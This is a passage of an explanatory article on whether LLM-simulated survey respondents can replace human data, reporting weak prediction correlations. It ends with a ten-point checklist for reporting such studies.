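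Wang and colleagues call this kind of usefulness statistical substitutability, meaning how far predictions can reduce the human data needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity. For a treatment effect, this depends on the correlation between predicted and human responses within each condition. In the Twin-2K-500 framing experiment, the twins came close to the average human effect, but that correlation was only 0.003, so the predictions could replace essentially none of the human data.

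In ten of the 12 experiments, the correlation was below 0.10 in size, enough to reduce the number of participants needed by less than 1%. The highest correlation was 0.26, which could reduce it by at most about 7%. The researchers then tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants if a study recruited only 90% of its planned number, which would require a correlation of at least 0.316. In 500 simulations of each experiment at the study's real size, the twins never made up for the missing participants.

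Wang and colleagues also tried a case that should have favoured the models because a respondent's party was directly relevant. In an earlier study, US Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Of six models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222. The largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%, and it required using the complete human sample to set the weight. When the researchers set the weight from a small sample, as someone trying to save money would have to, the results were often less precise than with human answers alone.

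The human answers removed much more of the bias. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates started 47 points away from the original study's figures, and correcting them with 500 human answers reduced the distance to 3.5 points, mostly because of those answers. The researchers also applied the correction to predictions for a different panel, which is valid only if the model makes the same errors in both populations. That panel had never answered these questions, so the result doesn't show that the corrected figures were right for it.

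### What to report, in order

Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) developed a disclosure tool to go with their advice in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. A paper that tests predictions of particular people's choices needs to report ten things in addition to the usual survey details.

1. State the claim, ideally before collecting the data, and name the score that will decide it. Otherwise readers may take a good match to a population as evidence about individuals, or not notice that the researcher chose the most flattering of several scores.

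2. Explain how each prediction connects to a person's answer, and how many pairs are missing because a participant dropped out or the model gave an unusable reply. A comparison of two anonymous piles of answers can look like an individual test when nobody has matched the answers to people.

3. Name the held-out unit: people, questions or whole studies. Describe how the researchers kept closely related answers out of the persona. This stops readers from assuming that a model trained on other people's answers to a question could also predict answers to a new one.

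4. Give scores computed within each item, and within each version of an item if an experiment has several. Say how many items had identical predictions for everyone, and how the average treats them. A high correlation over mixed questions may show only that the model knows which answers are popular.

5. Put the item-mean baseline beside the model's score, using the same people and the same measure. For unordered options, use the most common answer. An accuracy of 75% sounds impressive until readers learn that one guess for everyone scores 77%.

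6. Reassign the predictions to other people and report how far the score falls, along with the p-value. Do this within demographic groups as well if the claim goes beyond demographics. The test guards against crediting a model with insight because its simulated people differ from one another in believable ways.

7. Report the retest ceiling, the time between the two rounds, and which questions people answered twice. If there was no retest, say where the assumed ceiling comes from and how the conclusion changes with a lower one. Without a ceiling, readers can't tell the model's failures from people's inconsistency. A ceiling without the baseline from step 5 causes the opposite mistake, because a useless predictor can reach 90% of the retest score.

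8. Compare the spread of predictions with the spread of human answers, item by item. A small error can otherwise pass for a realistic population when the model has given nearly everyone the same answer. A realistic spread isn't evidence of individual fidelity either, so this figure belongs next to the correlation across people.

9. Break the results down by social group, with the number of people, the baseline and the retest for each. An overall score can hide a model's failure on a small group, and without the retest, readers may mistake a group's own inconsistency for bias in the model.

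10. Record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the settings for randomness and the number of runs, and report every configuration tried. Wang and colleagues give results for all six of their models and all three persona formats instead of picking a favourite afterwards. Readers could otherwise mistake the luckiest of eighteen combinations for what they should expect from the next one.
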